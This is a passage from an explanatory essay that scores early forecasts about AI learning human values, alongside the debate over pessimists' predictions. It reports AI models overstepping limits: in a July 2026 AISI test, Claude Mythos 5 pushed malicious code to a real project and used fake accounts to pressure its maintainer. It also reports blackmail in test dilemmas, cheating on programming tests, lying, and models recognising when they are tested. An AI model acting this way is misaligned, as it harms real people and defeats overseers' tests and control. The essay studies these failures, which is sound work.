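The same research shows that developers could easily be misled by good results on tests that resemble a model's training. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Even Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers about its own beliefs and about "Claude's" beliefs, so it had not fully taken on the character that its training described. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

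Lindsey, who works on interpretability at the same company, was more pessimistic overall in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Lindsey was describing alignment training in general, while Kutasov and colleagues tried several methods before finding one that generalised unusually well on the failures they studied.

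### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 a leading model showed the same gap outside fiction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what new models could do in a cyberattack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

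In the worst case, AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a common computer security exercise. Mythos 5 instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people or organisations. Across all the models on two exercises, AISI found 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to a passage of its technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

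Mythos 5 might have believed that everyone it dealt with was part of the simulation, in which case its fault would have been a mistaken belief rather than a lack of concern for people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated this possibility by rerunning the episode in a sealed copy of the original environment. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the justifications it gave were invalid.

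During the task, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

During some of the attacks, the model may still have believed that everyone around it was simulated, but that doesn't explain why it said, when asked, that real people would be hurt. It is still unclear how the failure happened. The model may not have used its knowledge of the harm while it was absorbed in the task, as GPT-3 may have failed to use what it knew about the moon landing. Or it may have used that knowledge and then found reasons to disregard it, which would be closer to the blackmail cases. The weak excuses in its reasoning suggest that the second happened at least some of the time.

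This case counts against Loosemore's argument. Mythos 5 is much more capable than the machine in his example that stacked blocks and discussed sonnets. It could say what its testers would object to, but did it anyway. Loosemore mistakenly treated the use of context as a single ability that a machine either has or lacks. Mythos 5 was very good at using context to work out how to complete the exercise, but bad at using it to work out where the exercise ended.

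The incident doesn't support the bleakest reading of Bensinger's slogan either. A machine with a fixed goal and no concern for people would have attacked whenever that was useful and safe. Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs, and the training experiments show that good conduct can extend well beyond the examples used to teach it. Later training can draw on what models learn about human values, and that knowledge sometimes governs what they do, but developers can't yet rely on it. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other developers' models, so the problem isn't confined to one company.

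Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI ran the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. To find out, researchers would need a test that the models can't recognise, which becomes harder to build as models get better at spotting tests.

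## Which forecasts were right, and how precise they were

By 2026 developers had built machines that learned most everyday human concepts by predicting text. Further training got these machines to act on human values much of the time, though not reliably. No early forecaster described all of this, but several described large parts of it. They wrote at very different times, and some committed to their forecasts much more firmly than others.

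| Forecaster | Human data | Learning method | What the machine would do | Kind of claim and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney, 1999–2006 | Ordinary text | Predicting text with a neural network | Learn much of what people know; no claim about values | Prediction; unsure whether unlabelled text would be enough |
| Hibbard, 2001–2004 | Faces, voices and body language; later also people's agreement | Labelled examples, then reinforcement learning | Recognise happiness, represent it and act on it | Proposal; he later gave up the 2001 design |
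| Legg, 2008 | Everyday talk, soap operas, arguments | None given | Represent human values, whatever its own goal | Prediction; fairly confident |
| Cannell, 2010–2015 | A human upbringing, then the internet | A design based on the brain | Think like people and share their values | Prediction and proposal; expected between about 2020 and 2030 |
| Loosemore, 2014 | None given | Many weak constraints at once | Understand what people mean and act on it | Prediction; confident |
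| Christiano, 2014–2017 | People's ratings of what the machine does | A reward model and reinforcement learning | Represent approval and act on it | Proposal; over 10% that advanced AI would come from current methods |
| Clark, 2015 | The online record of human life | Deep learning, with no training task given | Represent human concepts, perhaps ethical ones too | Conditional prediction; "tentative" |
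| Russell, 2015–2017 | Books, films and the web | Reading, and inferring goals from behaviour | Represent what people want and act on it | Prediction that machines would read; proposal for the rest |
| OpenAI's sentiment researchers, 2017 | Product reviews | Predicting the next character | Represent concepts useful for prediction | Prediction from one surprising result |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Human feedback, with text and video as extras | Reward modelling; pretraining in passing | Represent people's intentions and act on them | Proposal with stated assumptions |
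| Drexler, January 2019 | News, fiction, law, advice columns and more | Machine learning of no particular kind | Represent approval, for other systems to use | Proposal |
| Wentworth, August 2020 | Data about the world, then rough feedback | Prediction, then further training | Represent human values and perhaps act on them | Forecast; 70% for the first step, about 10% overall |

### Who foresaw which part

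Mahoney named both the data and the training task 20 years before GPT-2. Outside the small group who worked on compression, nobody else in the table named both until 2017. Clark, Russell and Drexler pointed to the written record but left open how a machine would learn from it. That was a large gap, because to build a program that reads for meaning, someone has to work out how reading works, whereas training a network to predict the next word takes only text and enough computing power.

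Russell and Drexler foresaw more clearly than Mahoney how the text would be useful. Mahoney wanted a machine that could pass for a person in conversation and had little interest in whether it would know that selling a dead father's medals might upset a sister. Legg was interested in this in 2008, and most of his examples were of people talking rather than writing.

Christiano has the best claim to have foreseen how developers would steer a model after pretraining. Hibbard had proposed using a learned scorer for much the same purpose in 2001, but developers took the method from Christiano and his colleagues.

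The people who most confidently expected machines to adopt human values have done worst. Cannell, Loosemore and Goertzel each gave a reason why a machine that understood people well would also treat them well. Claude Mythos 5's attacks in July 2026 show that understanding people is not enough to make a machine treat them well. The attacks don't strictly refute Cannell or Goertzel, because nobody has built Cannell's brain-like machine or raised one as Goertzel described. Wentworth also thought a machine might come to act on human values without any special effort, but he put the chance at about 10%.

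### Whether anyone put the parts together before GPT-2

Leike and his colleagues came closest in a paper published in November 2018, three months before GPT-2 appeared. They mentioned human text, unsupervised pretraining, concepts such as fairness that a capable machine might already have, and human feedback to direct the machine. But they scattered these ideas among many alternatives, and never said that the ideas would work together or that developers would choose them.

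Christiano may have privately foreseen most of what happened. He later wrote that by 2017 he expected human feedback to work well with language models, and that this expectation guided his choice of research at OpenAI, although he hadn't said so clearly in public. OpenAI's 2019 experiments on GPT-2 fit his account.

He also revisited forecasts he had shared with others in the autumn of 2018. He had given a 7.5% chance that by 2028 AI would have transformed the world after training on short tasks (under about 5,000 words) with human feedback or a cheap substitute for it. He gave another 7.5% to models trained this way being clever enough by 2028 but still needing years of engineering. These numbers cover the date as well as the method, so they understate how likely he thought the method was. Even so, he recalled that he had mainly expected something closer to AlphaZero, the game-playing program,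 with reinforcement learning using most of the computing power.

### What other people expected

A forecast deserves more credit if well-informed people expected something else. In 2015, Clark disputed what he called a common theme in recent writing, that the best new learning machines would be an alien form of intelligence. His opponents had the same technology in mind, deep learning on enormous amounts of data. They reasoned that such a machine would find patterns within patterns until its own engineers could no longer tell what it knew, and that its goals might be just as hard to understand.

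Clark agreed that engineers would not know in detail what the machine had learned, at least without further work, but denied that this made the machine alien. He was right to separate the two ideas. Researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside a leading language model, but anyone can talk to one about a divorce and see from its replies that it has learned roughly what a divorce is like.

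Other researchers expected general intelligence to come from games and simulations, with hardly any human data. The most impressive example was AlphaZero in 2017. According to DeepMind (2021), it beat world-champion programs at chess, shogi and Go, starting from only the basic rules. But it had to learn each game separately, so the natural next step was an agent that could learn many. In 2021, a year after GPT-3, DeepMind was training agents in XLand, a simulated world of coloured platforms, cubes and pyramids.

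A machine of this kind might have become very capable without learning anything about people. In the discussion of *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, one reader predicted that such agents would be very hard to align, because people would have to express human values in the limited language used to give the agents their goals. It is easy to say "put the purple ball next to the yellow pyramid" in such a language, but hard to say "don't frighten my grandmother." The same reader complained that the agents had to learn everything about the world from scratch, which takes a huge amount of data.

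Games did not lead to general intelligence. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024), which supports research on games, accepts that machines mastered Go, chess, poker and the Atari collection without becoming generally intelligent. But nobody could be sure of this in 2015, when some of the strongest laboratories were pursuing general intelligence through games.

A simple calculation shows how much the date matters. The information in a correct forecast, compared with what a sensible reader already believed, is

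log₂(forecaster's probability / reader's probability)

Clark gave no probabilities, so the percentages here are invented. Suppose a sensible reader in 2015 gave a 25% chance that general AI would learn mainly from human words and pictures, and that Clark would have said 75%. Clark's essay would then outscore the reader by log₂(0.75/0.25), or about 1.6 bits. After GPT-3 came out, the same reader might have said 90%. Someone who said 95% in August 2020 would have outscored the reader by log₂(0.95/0.90), or about 0.08 bits, a twentieth as much. Any plausible percentages would give the earlier forecast much more credit.

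### How language models changed Jan Leike's mind

Leike's account of the older expectations is useful because he shared them. He had worked on both the backflip experiment and the 2018 paper, and he later led alignment research at OpenAI. Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* preserves the opening of an essay he wrote in December 2022. He recalled that a few years earlier, general AI had seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in a wide range of games. He wrote that such agents would have been trying to survive or win, and "wouldn't know much about human values". Aligning them would have taken a lot of effort, starting with creating an objective that reflected what people want.

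Language models removed much of that work. In a 2023 interview Leike said that these models have learned a great deal about people, can explain what a given moral philosophy would recommend, and need fairly little data to learn a new way of behaving. Leike, who helped develop the steering methods, was also surprised by how well they worked. He had started the 2017 experiment thinking his team would probably not get such good results in the time available, and InstructGPT did much better than he had hoped.

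Leike wrote the 2022 essay to defend OpenAI's approach, and people's memories of what they used to expect are unreliable. But he was describing his own expectation, which had turned out wrong, and Christiano independently recalled expecting something similar.

The older picture has since become partly relevant again. Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that reinforcement learning had become a much bigger part of training since 2022. Some of the first models trained heavily with it behaved badly. For instance, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. At one point in 2025, Leike was nervous enough about this to write a memo to his colleagues at Anthropic, where he now worked.

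He later decided that the memo had been too gloomy. Anthropic measures such behaviour by having an auditing model try to tempt another model into misconduct, while a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, behaved much better than the Claude models of that May, and OpenAI's and Google's models had improved too. Six months before Mythos 5's attacks, Leike was more optimistic than he had ever been, but he still called the alignment of superintelligence unsolved, because current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what a model does.

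### Why the forecasts are hard to score

Anyone who looks through old essays for correct predictions will find some, whether or not their authors had any special insight. Edge published well over a hundred answers to its 2015 question. Suppose that 100 people make independent guesses about thinking machines, and that each guess has a 3% chance of resembling the future by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

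1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The existence of one essay like Clark's is weak evidence that philosophers could predict what would happen. His argument is better evidence, because he gave a reason that later events bore out, and lucky guesses usually come without one.

It would help to know how many of the other contributors agreed with Clark. A fair count would need a random sample of answers, rather than starting with the memorable ones, and would still be rough. If 2 of 30 sampled answers shared his view, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 22%. Clark's own remark that the alien picture of AI was common is weak evidence, because writers like to believe they disagree with the majority. Leike's and Christiano's later statements about their own mistaken expectations are stronger evidence that the forecast was not obvious.

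Searching for correct forecasts also tends to pick out each author's best sentence. Clark gave a good account of where machines would get their concepts, but he also suggested that people could avoid trouble by treating the machines with respect. Mahoney chose the right objective but was wrong about the amount of text by a factor of thousands. Quoting only what they got right makes them look more far-sighted than they were.

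Clark's forecast is easy to credit because it is vague. He expected machines to have a model of the world with "much in common with our own", but he didn't say how much. The study in which language models picked the odd one out of three objects supports him, and the study of how typical robins and penguins are as birds counts partly against him, but his wording is compatible with both. Mahoney's range of 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters was precise enough to be badly wrong, which makes it more informative about what he believed.

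Christiano's estimate for prosaic AI, "more than 10%", is in between, because it could mean 11% or 90%. Forecasters often score a probability by squaring its distance from the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If advanced AI comes from current methods, a forecast of 11% scores 0.79 and one of 90% scores 0.01. Christiano gave only a lower limit, which was enough for his argument but can't be scored.

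Wentworth's essay is the main one with probabilities that can. His 70% for a simple representation of human values scores

If true: (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09

If false: (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49

Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Nobody can score Wentworth's forecast yet, because researchers have neither found such a representation nor shown that none exists. His later figure of at least 85% was for a narrower claim, so it would need a separate score.

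Even a clear result would be little evidence of how good Wentworth's probabilities are. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely come true, and we can't judge that from one case. Even twenty cases would hardly be enough, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be right in 14 of them on average but quite often in only 12, which is the average for someone whose "70%" forecasts come true 60% of the time.

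### The dispute over what the pessimists predicted

The pessimists made forecasts too, and people disagree about what those forecasts were. Matthew Barnett started the best-known debate about this in 2023 with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He disputed a claim he attributed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that human values would be hard to specify. He did not accuse the Institute of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand those values. By specifying values, he meant producing a function that people could use to look up how good or bad any outcome is. A machine that understood values perfectly might still lie about them or say nothing, and then people would have no such function.

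Barnett thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came close to providing one. People could describe an outcome to it and get a judgment about as sensible as an ordinary person's. It also generally did what they meant, not just what they literally said. He concluded that specifying human values, one of the two hard problems the institute had described, was easier than its writers had expected. He left open how hard it would be to solve the other problem, getting a machine to pursue those values once they were specified.

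He had good quotations to support his claim. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, a device that grants wishes gets someone's mother out of a burning building in a way that kills her, because the wish left out nearly everything that mattered. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, also of the institute, described the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. He called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI. Yudkowsky's "Magical Categories" also supports the claim, since it says the real problem was communication.

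Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which answers people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because all of it had to get into the machine's preferences, and that getting it into the machine's predictions was a different and much easier job. He compared GPT-4's grasp of values to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might really need bearings, but better ones are no reason to expect that anyone can build it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that two minds that predict the world very well will make similar predictions, since there is only one world to check them against, but that two minds that are very good at steering events may steer towards quite different ends.

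Bensinger asked for a passage in which the institute said that alignment was hard because machines were bad at language. He argued that if this had been an important belief, someone there would have written it down at some point in 20 years. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected machines to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before they could match people at science.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes a passage from the institute's technical agenda that supports both sides. The passage says that a system must pursue its makers' goals as well as be smart enough to work them out, which is Bensinger's point, made years before GPT-4. But it also calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions in a form a machine can read, even for simple tasks, and suggests that a machine might learn values from data, as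 other systems learn to recognise cats. The institute therefore expected specification to be difficult and thought learning might be the way round it, but never claimed that learning would solve the whole problem.

Barnett's point about timing is well supported. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another writer's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Machines have understood English sentences for years, and for most of that time they could do little else of importance. Defenders point out that the other writer expected only that the gap would be shorter than the few decades computers took to go from playing legal chess to beating grandmasters, so the remark may yet prove right. But a reader of the institute's work in 2010 would not have expected a long period in which people could ask a fairly harmless machine for moral advice.

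Other readers had understood the pessimists the same way Barnett did. A December 2022 column in Quanta Magazine said that alignment researchers saw machines' inability to discern what people want as a threat to human existence. *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023) describes the early literature as usually assuming that people would have to give a machine its goals in computer code or mathematical symbols. Rohin Shah, who joined the field in late 2017, later wrote that he had at first thought of the problem as constructing a function for a machine to maximise, a view he now considered clearly wrong. Since this misreading was so common, the pessimists' writing is at least partly to blame for it.

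The two sides also used "human values" differently. Barnett meant the judgments people give when asked. The institute's writers sometimes meant what people would want if they knew far more and had thought for far longer, and asking GPT-4 doesn't reveal that. This difference explains some of the confusion, but it is a weak defence of the older predictions because, as Barnett noted, Yudkowsky had said his warnings were about the much lower standard of an AI that doesn't kill everyone.

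A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but thought he had worded it carelessly. He restated it as a claim about behaviour. He said that around 2015 many people who worried about AI expected a general system to follow a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme, but that language models usually do what their users mean.

Bensinger argued that values should be harder to instil than knowledge because reality "bites back" against false beliefs. He reasoned that a machine that is bad at chemistry will make mistakes elsewhere too, but a machine can be excellent at chemistry without caring about people at all. A reader replied that training can also bite back. If half of the training examples reward treating people properly, a model that learns the wrong values will score badly on them, just as it would if it learned false facts.

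Bensinger replied with the example of a machine that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. If it believes that pleasing its trainers is the best way to get the chance, it will do as well on the training examples as a machine with the right values, so training will not favor either one. Nothing Barnett said about GPT-4 answers this. But Bensinger had also asked for specific ways a machine's skill with language could help with alignment, and some now exist. Language models judge one another's answers during training, and practice in giving ethical advice has made Claude models behave better when they have an incentive to act unethically themselves.
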